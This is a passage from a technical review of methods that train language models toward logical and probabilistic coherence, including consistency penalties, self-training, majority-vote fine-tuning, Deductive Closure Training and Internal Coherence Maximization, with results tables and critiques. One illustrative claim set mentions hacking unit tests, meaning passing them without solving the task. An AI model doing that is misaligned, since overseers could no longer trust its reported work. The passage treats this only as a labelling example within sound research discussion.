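The transitivity result is the best evidence that training on one rule can improve another. The average transitivity profit fell from 0.0036 in the untrained model to 0.0015 over the ten runs, although Dragonevskiy had predicted that training on pairs of claims would not improve coherence on rules that need three claims. Training on facts alone had raised the profit to 0.020, so the penalty and anchor together also prevented damage from ordinary fine-tuning.

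There are two reasons for caution about this transfer. The untrained model was already almost coherent on transitivity, so there was little to improve. The runs without the anchor also did not beat the untrained model: their average profit was 0.006, against 0.004 for the untrained model. The improvement may so depend on the anchor, but Dragonevskiy gives no transitivity figure for the models trained with the anchor alone.

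Conjunction, another rule that training did not use, gave a similar result in the first experiment. The average profit was 0.070 for the untrained model, 0.118 after training on facts and 0.069 with the penalty. Dragonevskiy concludes that, as he had predicted, the penalty did not improve conjunction. But in that experiment it did not improve transitivity over the untrained model either. For both rules, the penalty mainly prevented the damage from ordinary fine-tuning.

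### New wording and another model

Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The median negation profit fell from 0.086 in the control models to almost zero, and the cross-format profit halved. Accuracy on facts was 0.822, compared with 0.776 for the controls, although the trained models again had the anchor's extra labels.

The mean negation profit fell much less than the median, from 0.221 to 0.076. The mean would be 0.076 if the model were perfectly coherent on 85% of pairs and gave both claims the same certain answer on the other 15%. The median does not reflect such failures, but it is the only negation figure Dragonevskiy reports for the Qwen models.

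He also tested the Phi models on a wording of negation that was not in the training data. With the new phrase for "it is false that", the median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control models. With the trained phrase, it was below 0.00001. Most of the improvement carried over to the new phrase, so the training was only partly specific to the old one. The test covered one new phrase in one language, and its claims came from the same templates as the training data.

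### Coherence and certainty in the 7B model

The method was less reliable on Qwen2.5-7B. The median negation profit fell from 0.118 to zero, but the training failed the other three criteria. The cross-format profit fell by a factor of 1.9, just short of the required 2. Accuracy on facts did not keep up with that of the control models, and too few runs were stable. In one of the four runs, accuracy on facts fell to 0.513, which is close to guessing.

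Dragonevskiy had copied the weights λ and μ from the smaller model. He later halved λ to 0.15 in two runs and raised μ to 0.8 in two others. None of the four runs collapsed, and accuracy on facts was between 0.76 and 0.80. This suggests the right balance between penalty and anchor depends on the model, but four exploratory runs cannot establish what that balance should be.

A different problem concerns the low incoherence that he had measured in the 7B model before any training. He defined the informativeness of a probability p as

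1 − H(p) / H(0.5)

where H is entropy. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.53 for 0.9 and 1 for complete certainty. The 7B model's informativeness was close to 1 on almost every kind of question, including questions about invented things, for which no answer could be known. It was coherent on many checks partly because it was certain of nearly everything. The profit does not distinguish such a model from a well-informed one.

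SmolLM3-3B, from a different developer, did better, showing much more certainty about real things than about invented ones. Dragonevskiy therefore suspects that the excessive certainty comes from how the Qwen models were trained rather than from their size. He measured informativeness only before training, so some of the coherence gained through training may also have come from greater certainty.

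### A bettor that finds its own bets

In these experiments, the training program is given a list of related claims and calculates the best bet from a formula. Ordinary text comes with no such list, so Dragonevskiy replaced the formula with a small neural network that selects where to bet.

For each decision, the network divided its stake among four real pairs and four decoys. A decoy might combine one claim with the negation of an unrelated claim, so it offered no guaranteed profit whatever the model's probabilities. The network was given the probabilities and some surface features, such as how many words the two claims shared, but not whether the pair was real. It learned to put about 75% of its stake on the real pairs, up from 50% at the start.

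Language models trained against this network became about as coherent as those trained with the formula. Their accuracy on facts was 0.836, but their accuracy on chained questions was only 0.735, compared with 0.914 before.

The network's training signal was the guaranteed profit, which the program could calculate only because it had a record of which claims were related. Dragonevskiy nevertheless describes the network as finding profitable bets without anyone telling it which are valid. The experiment shows that a network can learn to recognize related claims from such examples, but not that it could do so in free text, where the profit would be unknown.

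### Why the successful version needs labels

The penalty doesn't require correct answers, but the task loss and the anchor both need them. Dragonevskiy could provide them because capitals and the heights of mountains are easy to look up. The successful version therefore adds coherence to supervised training rather than replacing it.

A developer could still apply the penalty to questions whose answers nobody knows and apply the anchor to other questions, as Dragonevskiy did with his claims about invented things. That might prevent collapse on the unlabelled questions too. He did not test whether it makes the answers to such questions more accurate, since his accuracy tests used new facts of the same kinds as the labelled ones.

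He also compared training with moving an untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent point, which takes less computation. This correction raised accuracy on negation pairs but lowered it slightly on pairs of phrasings, and he concludes that training is more reliable. The comparison gave training an advantage, because the trained models had learned from labelled facts and the corrected model had not. A fairer test would apply the correction to a model trained on the same facts without the penalty, which would show whether the penalty helps a developer who already has those labels.

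### Self-training in an artificial language

Two other studies trained models toward coherence without using correct answers. In the earlier one, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models from scratch on an artificial language whose only sentences state that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. The training texts came from 15 simulated authors, each with a consistent ordering of the objects that partly differed from the others'. The researchers measured a model's degree of belief by hiding the relation in a sentence and recording the probability the model assigned to "before".

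The resulting models were often inconsistent, although every author was consistent. An earlier study with the same language, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, attributes this to how models combine their sources. For each sentence, the model's belief roughly matches the share of authors who assert it. Suppose three authors hold the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, so a model that follows the majority on each sentence believes three claims that cannot all be true.

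Betz and Richardson then trained the models on texts the models had generated. At each of 300 steps, a model continued prompts built from sentences it strongly believed. The program kept the highest-scoring texts, hid the relation in each sentence and trained the model to restore it. No filter removed inconsistent texts. For every ten sentences of its own, the model trained on four from the original texts, which probably kept it from drifting far from those texts.

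This self-training improved several kinds of coherence. The models came closer to satisfying the multiplication rule, which requires the probability of two statements together to be the same whichever one comes first in the calculation. Their beliefs also depended less on the order of earlier statements in the prompt. The probabilities of a statement and its negation already summed to nearly 1, which is almost automatic here because "before" and "after" are alternatives for the same blank.

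Violations of transitivity also became less frequent, but the measure has a flaw similar to that of the semantic loss. It requires the probability of "A before C" to be at least the product of the probabilities of "A before B" and "B before C". With the three authors above, those two probabilities are each 2/3, so their product is 4/9, while the probability of "A before C" is 1/3. The measure counts this as a violation, but the probabilities are coherent because a random choice among the three orderings produces them. A model can therefore improve its score by becoming more certain of one ordering. The earlier study found that beliefs became more informative as self-training reduced inconsistency. This rules out a collapse to 0.5, but it is also consistent with greater certainty having produced part of the gain.

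Betz and Richardson also introduced a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that continued to generate and train on new texts came to believe the statement and adjusted related beliefs without becoming less coherent overall. Comparison models trained on the statement and a fixed record of their earlier beliefs. Their beliefs became completely uninformative, and the transitivity measures more than quadrupled. Training on a model's own beliefs therefore helped only if the model kept generating new texts that reflected the change.

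None of this shows an effect on accuracy, because the language describes no real objects and a model can be right only about the authors' shared assumptions.

### Beliefs that should not drift

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained for a kind of coherence that involves only one question. They asked a model to answer the same multiple-choice question again and again while it could see its earlier answers. Those answers contain no new information about the world, so the model should not, on average, change its mind. This condition is called the *martingale property*. If θₙ is the model's set of probabilities for the next answer after it has given n answers, then

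E[θₙ₊ₖ | first n answers] = θₙ

for every later step k. Individual probabilities may move up or down, but their expected value must stay the same.

Suppose a model initially gives option B a probability of 0.6. If it answers B, its probability for B on the next round rises to 0.8, and if it answers anything else, the probability falls to 0.3. The expected value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, so the property holds. If the probability rose to 0.9 after an answer of B, the expected value would be 0.66, and the model would become more confident in B on average without having learned anything.

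Kim and colleagues found this kind of drift in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Its average probabilities changed during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model a few of its earlier answers to the plain question, called "seed" answers, reduced the drift.

They then trained the model to start with the probability it would otherwise have settled on. The loss moves the model's average prediction for one answer toward its average prediction for a later answer, at most six answers ahead. In the example, it would move 0.60 toward 0.66. The later prediction serves as a pseudo-label, so the method does not use the correct answers. It assumes that the settled probability is better, although the martingale property would also hold if the later prediction moved back to 0.60.

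The training questions came from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Drift fell substantially on new questions from that set and on two other sets, AI2-ARC (school science) and TinyMMLU (academic subjects). It also fell in a second model, OLMo-3-7B. The table gives Llama's accuracy and then its Brier score, which appears to be summed over the answer options.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
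|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, untrained | 61.2%, 0.563 | 80.5%, 0.298 | 78.0%, 0.345 |
| One seed answer, untrained | 59.2%, 0.535 | 77.8%, 0.397 | 74.0%, 0.384 |
| One seed answer, trained | 62.3%, 0.502 | 81.5%, 0.357 | 78.0%, 0.354 |
| Five seed answers, untrained | 61.2%, 0.509 | 80.7%, 0.328 | 78.0%, 0.432 |
| Five seed answers, trained | 62.2%, 0.512 | 80.5%, 0.287 | 77.0%, 0.330 |

Accuracy hardly differed between the trained model and the plain-question baseline. With five seed answers, the trained model had a better Brier score than the baseline on all three sets, but with one seed answer, its score was better only on TinyMMLU. When the trained and untrained models were given the same number of seed answers, training improved the Brier score in five of the six comparisons.

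The results are less favourable on the logarithmic score. Giving the trained model five seed answers worked far better than asking the plain question, but on TinyMMLU and AI2-ARC, giving the untrained model five seed answers worked better still. Much of the gain on that score therefore came from the seed answers rather than training. The method is meant to make seed answers unnecessary, yet Kim and colleagues report the trained model's accuracy and calibration only with at least one seed answer.

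They conclude that the martingale property is necessary for rational beliefs but not sufficient. A model that always gives the same wrong answer with certainty satisfies it.

### Training forecasters

A coherence reward would be most useful in forecasting, because real outcomes arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in training on outcomes alone. An event with a 60% chance either happens or does not, so a model can improve its reward by moving its forecasts for the training questions toward 0% or 100%, without finding better evidence. The paper proposes additional rewards for sound reasoning and for coherent answers to related questions. For example, a model that predicts an election would also have to predict who will lead the polls in October.

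Coherence would not solve this problem by itself, since forecasts of 0% and 100% can be coherent. The related questions might still help if they have outcomes of their own, because each outcome provides another test of the model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues proposed the idea but did not train a model with it. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the linear program for the arbitrage profit as the reward. The program gives an exact score for a whole set of forecasts, which may make the training signal less noisy than a learned reward model's score.

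Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model partly on consistency and scored it on real events. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the original forecasts, searching the web for news published before each question's release. Another model wrote related questions, and GPT-5.1 forecast those too. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, to read all the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning, and produce a revised probability for each question.

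They use an example to explain the purpose of the reasoning. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which case holds, but the reasoning might show that one forecast relied on better evidence.

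The loss has three terms with nearly equal weights:

- the Brier score on questions with known outcomes
- a consistency penalty
- the squared distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts

The consistency penalty covers three rules. The probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to 1, as must those of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes, and a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Of the other two terms, one keeps forecasts close to real outcomes and the other keeps them close to the original forecasts.

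The test used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, after all the training questions had resolved. Averaged over three training runs, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule. For sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, the sum of the probabilities typically differed from 1 by about 0.47 before training and about 0.15 after.

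Yuan and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. Negative percentages are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent forecast | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained language model removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model was the most accurate, although it left some violations. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast helped a little, whereas the corrections that Paleka and colleagues tried with GPT-4o-mini did not.

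Most of the trained model's advantage depended on GPT-5.1's reasoning. Without it, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The nearest coherent forecast, which uses no outcomes, gave about the same improvement. Asking GPT-5.1 related questions led it to collect more evidence, which the trained model could combine. This benefit could occur even if the consistency penalty contributed nothing. The training also used real outcomes, and Chandak and colleagues had already found that training on outcomes alone can improve both accuracy and consistency.

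The new questions were about later events, but training and testing used the same three rules. It is unknown whether the revised forecasts also became more consistent on other rules, such as those for conditional probabilities. The training left GPT-5.1 itself unchanged, so its forecasts are as inconsistent as before when a user asks it directly.

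## Self-training on answers selected for consistency

Betz and Richardson trained models on texts the models had generated, without filtering out inconsistent ones. Other self-training methods keep only statements or answers that are consistent with one another, and some repeat the process with the updated model. These methods have no answer key, so they have to assume that true answers agree with one another more than false ones do.

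### Fine-tuning on majority answers

The simplest filter is to have the model answer the same question several times and keep the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this vote as a way to answer questions, with the model writing out its reasoning each time. Voting improved accuracy on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks, and the paper suggested also using it to produce training data. It works if correct solutions all lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones.

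Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tried this with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model. They sampled 32 solutions to each training question, found the most frequent answer and kept every solution that reached it. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20%. Two solutions get $108. A third omits the appetizer and gets $96, so the program discards it. Huang and colleagues wrote each remaining solution in four formats, with or without the reasoning and with or without worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned the model on all of them.

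With voting at test time, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 63.4% to 67.9% on ANLI-A3, which asks whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. A single answer from the trained model was about as accurate as a vote among the original model's answers, and sometimes more accurate. Accuracy also improved on tasks that were not in the training data. People had supplied a few worked solutions for the prompts, but no correct answers to the training questions.

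The training data included solutions even when the most common answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues argue that these do little harm because wrong answers usually win with fewer votes, and so contribute fewer solutions. If 29 of 32 solutions to a question agree, all 29 become training examples, while a leading answer with 10 votes contributes only 10. But a mistake that the model makes nearly every time contributes as many examples as a well-known fact.

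### Preference pairs from vote counts

Fine-tuning on majority answers makes no use of the solutions that lose the vote. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, use them as examples of what to avoid. For each mathematics problem, the model writes eight solutions. The program picks one that reaches the most frequent answer, y⁺, and one that reaches the least frequent, y⁻. In the first round it drops the problem if fewer than half of the solutions agree on the leading answer. Training then minimizes

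L = −w · ln σ( β · [ ln(M(y⁺) / M₀(y⁺)) − ln(M(y⁻) / M₀(y⁻)) ] ) − (w / |y⁺|) · ln M(y⁺)

M is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a solution, and M₀ is the probability it assigned at the start of the round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and |y⁺| is the length of the preferred solution. The part with σ makes y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻, and the rest is ordinary fine-tuning on y⁺.

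The weight w is the difference in votes between the most and least common answers, divided by eight. If the answers are 108 five times, 96 twice and 90 once, w is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A vote of seven to one gives 0.75, so a wrong answer that wins by that margin gets more weight than a correct one that wins narrowly.

Prasad and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 with no instruction training. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after two rounds of training, unless otherwise noted.

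| Training method | Correct answers used in the loss? | Single answer | Vote among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 41.2% | 51.8% |
| Pairs chosen by a separate reward model | no | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | no | 56.7% | 62.6% |
| Pairs chosen by votes, one round | no | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Pairs chosen by votes | no | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| Pairs chosen by correctness | yes | 64.3% | 72.6% |
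| Pairs chosen by correctness, plus new problems with votes | yes | 66.6% | 74.8% |

Training on pairs chosen by votes worked almost as well as training on pairs chosen with an answer key, and much better than fine-tuning on majority answers. Prasad and colleagues still used about 800 labelled problems to set the voting threshold and decide which version of each model to keep.

The second round raised the accuracy of single answers by 2.9 points but did not raise the accuracy of the vote. It made the model more likely to give the answer that a vote would have selected. The same happened with pairs chosen by correctness. The first round raised the accuracy of the vote by almost 20 points. Some of that gain may come from learning how to set out a solution, which a model without instruction training often does badly.

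On MATH, which contains harder competition problems, two rounds of training raised single-answer accuracy from 14.5% to 19.7%. Prasad and colleagues also tried ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. It has no training set, so they trained on reworded or altered versions of the test puzzles, without solutions. Puzzle accuracy rose by 6.5 points. Complete solution tables rarely matched, so in the first round an answer needed only two of sixteen votes to be selected.

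That low threshold makes sense for puzzles with many possible answers, because two independent mistakes will rarely produce the same table. But on a yes-or-no question, every mistake leads to the same wrong answer, so a majority shows only which answer the model gives more often.

Training also made the model's sampled answers agree more often. In the second round, Prasad and colleagues had to draw extra, more varied solutions to find answers that lost the vote, and they raised the vote threshold on GSM8K from 50% to 70%. Later methods recount the votes throughout training and use them as a reward in reinforcement learning.

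### Deductive Closure Training

Voting on the answers to one question cannot detect whether the winning answer contradicts the answer to another question. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) instead compare different statements in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. Their method relies on the observation that a model can often detect a contradiction between two claims even when it cannot identify which one is false.

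The procedure begins with a *seed*, a statement supplied by either the model or a trusted source. The model writes further statements that follow from the seed and others that contradict it, then separately estimates the probability that each statement is true. A program goes through every way of labeling the statements true or false and multiplies the probabilities of the labels in each combination. It excludes the combinations that break a logical link between statements and selects the most probable one that remains.

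Suppose the seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model derives "The UK is famous for country music" (probability 0.3) and generates the contradicting statement "Country music originated in the United States" (probability 0.8).

| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.144 | No |
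| True | True | False | 0.036 | Yes |
| True | False | True | 0.336 | No |
| True | False | False | 0.084 | No |
| False | True | True | 0.096 | Yes |
| False | True | False | 0.024 | Yes |
| False | False | True | 0.224 | Yes |
| False | False | False | 0.056 | Yes |

The third row matches the model's separate beliefs and is the most probable, but it contradicts itself. The most probable consistent row has a probability of 0.224 and makes the seed false, although the model had assigned the seed a probability above 0.5. This method selects only that row, whereas the semantic loss would add up the probabilities of all the consistent rows. The developer fine-tunes the model on the statement about the United States and, for fact-checking tasks, on examples that label the other two statements false.

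Here the related statements corrected the seed. If the model had instead given the implication 0.7 and the contradiction 0.3, the second row would have been the best consistent combination, with a probability of 0.294, and training would have reinforced two falsehoods. The logical links can also be wrong. Akyürek and colleagues found that 74 of 100 generated implications and contradictions were valid. When the model checked each link again and the program dropped the doubtful ones, 27 of the remaining 33 were valid.

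The experiments tested the method with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. In the version without outside labels, the model wrote fewer than 100 distinct seeds.

| Method | Accuracy on CREAK |
|---|---|
| Prompt with four labelled examples, no training | 71.7% |
| Training on seeds alone | 80.0% |
| Training on seeds and related statements, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
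| Full method | 83.5% |
| Full method with links checked twice | 83.7% |

The consistency step improved accuracy by 6 points when the related statements were present. But training on the seeds alone produced most of the gain over prompting. Results varied by several points between runs, and Akyürek and colleagues found no significant difference between the seed-only version and the full method.

A further test checked consistency on new content, using 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. The share of pairs that the model called both true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%, and the share it got entirely right rose from 36.8% to 49.6%. However, the reported accuracies imply that the share it called both false rose from 18.4% to 27.6%. Calling both false is consistent, because someone can grow up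 in neither place, but one of the two answers is still wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model answering "false" more often. Training on seeds alone again did nearly as well, with 20.4% of pairs called both true.

Deductive Closure Training can also add new facts to a model when the seed statements come from outside it. After ordinary fine-tuning on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", a model correctly answered only 2.2% of reversed questions, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is. Deductive Closure Training raised this to 48.3%. The model had often generated the reversed sentence as an implication, so it trained on many of the answers directly. The method also spreads the consequences of false statements. When researchers inserted 1,000 deliberately false facts, the model answered 15.4% of questions about their consequences in line with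 those facts, compared with 4.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that training with a simplified version of the method cannot lower a model's average chance of answering a question correctly if two conditions hold. First, when the model generates that question, the seed behind it must be correct with probability at least p. Second, seeing a correct seed must multiply the model's average chance of answering correctly by at least 1/p. If 80% of seeds are correct, for example, a correct seed has to raise a 50% chance to at least 62.5%. The simplified version omits the consistency step, so the proof explains how related statements can help but not why selecting consistent ones should.

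### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, label a whole set of examples together. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, looks for true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and P is the model's probability. The sum is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. It is high if the model, having seen all the others, could confidently guess each one. I counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

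Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the task. Calling all four claims true would make the labels easy to predict, but claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, nor can 3 and 4. Labelling claims 2 and 4 true and the others false avoids both contradictions, but so does the reverse. Only mutual predictability distinguishes the two labellings. It is higher for the intended one because a model that has learned what "harmless" means can predict those labels more easily.

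There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so a program searches step by step. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight. It then picks another example, shows the model the existing labels and assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability. If this label contradicts that of another example, the program tries the consistent labels for the two examples and keeps those with the best score. It accepts the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by Δ, it accepts the result with probability exp(−Δ / T), where T decreases during the search. Accepting some decreases in U allows the program to correct early mistakes. It can also return to examples that already have labels.

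The penalty I is weak by itself. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice and α starts at 50, so removing a contradiction initially raises U as much as increasing the summed log-probability by 0.04. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions, so the program repairs them explicitly.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels and measured accuracy on new examples. The 8B model judged whether solutions to GSM8K problems are correct. The 70B model judged whether answers to TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions, are true, and which of two chatbot replies from Alpaca is more helpful and harmless.

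| Source of training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.1% | 92.0% | not reported |
| One human judgment per example | not reported | not reported | 65.5% |
| Majority vote among ten labels from GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Internal Coherence Maximization | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

Without training, the models scored about 48%, 60% and 50%. The generated labels therefore recovered nearly all the benefit of correct ones. On another task, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, the method reached 80%, while human judges reached 60%.

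Wen and colleagues interpret this as *elicitation*, meaning that the pretrained model already has the concept and only needs to be shown when to use it. One test supports this interpretation: labels that were as accurate as the method's but had errors in random places produced clearly worse results. The method's errors are presumably easier to learn from because they fit the model's own idea of the task.

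They also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A separate reward model that Anthropic used in production scored this assistant, on average, as highly as one trained with high-quality human labels. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But with 5,000 examples, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained without them.

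Removing the logical rules lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always assigned every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to the method's performance and that the rules mainly prevent this collapse. They report accuracy but not whether the fine-tuned models contradict themselves less.

### When the most coherent labels follow another concept

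Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method was bound to fail. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun and made pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun". They asked the model only to judge which poem is better. The method did no better than chance, because a pretrained model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun. The labels could still be perfectly consistent with each other and with that concept.

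The method has a more serious problem when the examples contain a pattern that the model recognizes more easily than truth. Suppose there are 100 mathematics problems, each with two solutions, and a professor has endorsed one solution to each at random. If the model can predict each label that favours the endorsed solution from the other such labels with probability 0.95, the mutual predictability of these labels is 100 · ln 0.95, or about −5. If it can predict each correct label from the other correct labels with probability 0.75, their mutual predictability is about −29. The method would then select the endorsed labels over the correct ones, and no rule about pairs would prevent this, because the endorsed labels never contradict each other.

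Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on such data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one, a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute, a model repeatedly relabels examples after seeing its own earlier labels. Others used *probes*, simple formulas that extract a judgment from the model's internal activity. Such a probe can be trained without labels to give a claim and its negation confident, opposite scores. The study did not include Internal Coherence Maximization itself or any fine-tuning, though earlier work had found that the relabelling method produces labels of similar accuracy to those from Internal Coherence Maximization.

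Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods when the prompt mentioned a professor's opinion, as in the example above. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion stands out more to the model than these other changes.

In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. So stating the intended concept in the prompt was not enough to make the methods label by it.

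The benchmarks in Wen and colleagues' study contain a fair mix of true and false examples, but someone trying to detect malicious computer commands may have almost no examples of them to learn from. Canavan and colleagues measured how well each method ranked malicious command sequences above safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. On GSM8K, however, some probes worked as well when trained only on incorrect solutions as when trained on a balanced set, though they did worse when trained only on correct ones.

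Some questions also have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident judgments on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the values. The methods gave both about the same confidence, even those that judged the mathematics well.

Two remedies helped in some cases. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some track truth. On the political statements, only some of these combinations tracked factual correctness at least as closely as political leaning. The other was to add labelled examples from an easy task, such as which of two numbers is larger. A probe trained only on that task scored 0.87 on malicious commands with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. No combination was reliable across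 all the tests. Outside a benchmark, a developer would also lack the correct labels needed to notice the failure.

### A theory of self-improvement

If a model can improve without new answers, the information must come from somewhere. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that it comes from pretraining. They use "coherence" in a sense of their own, for the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers. If a₁, …, aₙ are the answers to n questions, their score is

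χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It gives 0.175 to each of four other combinations, which pair mustard or some other sauce on burgers with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. Mustard is therefore more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, with a score of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74 against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

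Internal Coherence Maximization scores answers differently, by predicting each one from all the others, including those that come later. On its own, this mutual predictability can favour an improbable set of answers if they strongly support one another. Suppose the pair with mayonnaise on both had a probability of only 0.01, and the other four pairs shared the rest equally. Knowing that someone puts mayonnaise on burgers would still make mayonnaise on fries certain, and vice versa, so this pair would have the best possible mutual predictability, 0, compared with −2 for mustard and ketchup. Under Qiu and colleagues' score, it would rank last, with −6.64 compared with −2.01 for each of the other pairs.

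The theory connects χ to accuracy through data compression. An answer set with score χ takes about −χ bits to describe, and simple descriptions are less likely to fit known answers by luck. If N randomly chosen questions have known answers, then with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on those questions differs from accuracy on all questions by at most

√[ (−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N ]

With δ = 0.05, the limit for an answer set that takes 100 bits is 32 percentage points when N is 1,000 and 10 points when N is 10,000.

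The value of χ depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of a method that balances fit to the known answers against description length. The bound is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the distribution that produces the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available because it has learned from the most data.

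The theorem assumes that the probability of a set of answers does not depend on the order in which the model sees them, which is only approximately true of language models. It also concerns extremely unlikely failures, since δ has to be far smaller than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a 100-bit answer set. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method that maximizes a lower limit need not be the most accurate in practice. They did not compare their method with other ways of preventing overfitting.

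The theorem also assumes that some answers are known, but the methods it is meant to explain use none. To cover this case, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximizing χ alone is equivalent to balancing χ against known answers, provided the number of unlabelled questions is right, because pretraining has already taught the model many correct answers. They support the conjecture with an informal argument but do not prove it.

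A small experiment tested whether raising χ improves accuracy. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 100 GSM8K questions, then revised its answers over 40 rounds while seeing its answers to other questions. Its parameters did not change. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on these questions and from about 30% to 40% on questions outside the set. Some runs collapsed without an anchor, so the researchers sampled half of the revised answers as the model would have given them at the start. They also report an average peak accuracy of 45.9%, but this figure averages the best round of each run, and identifying that round requires the correct answers.

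Qiu and colleagues consider whether the procedure could settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that most such accounts would score low because pretraining data contradicts them, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their argument assumes that what people write is a good guide to what is correct. Wen and colleagues' result on TruthfulQA supports this assumption, since a large model's labels were nearly as useful as correct ones on questions designed around popular errors. Canavan and colleagues' result on political statements counts against it, because the model's most accessible distinction was between left and right.

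## Reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards

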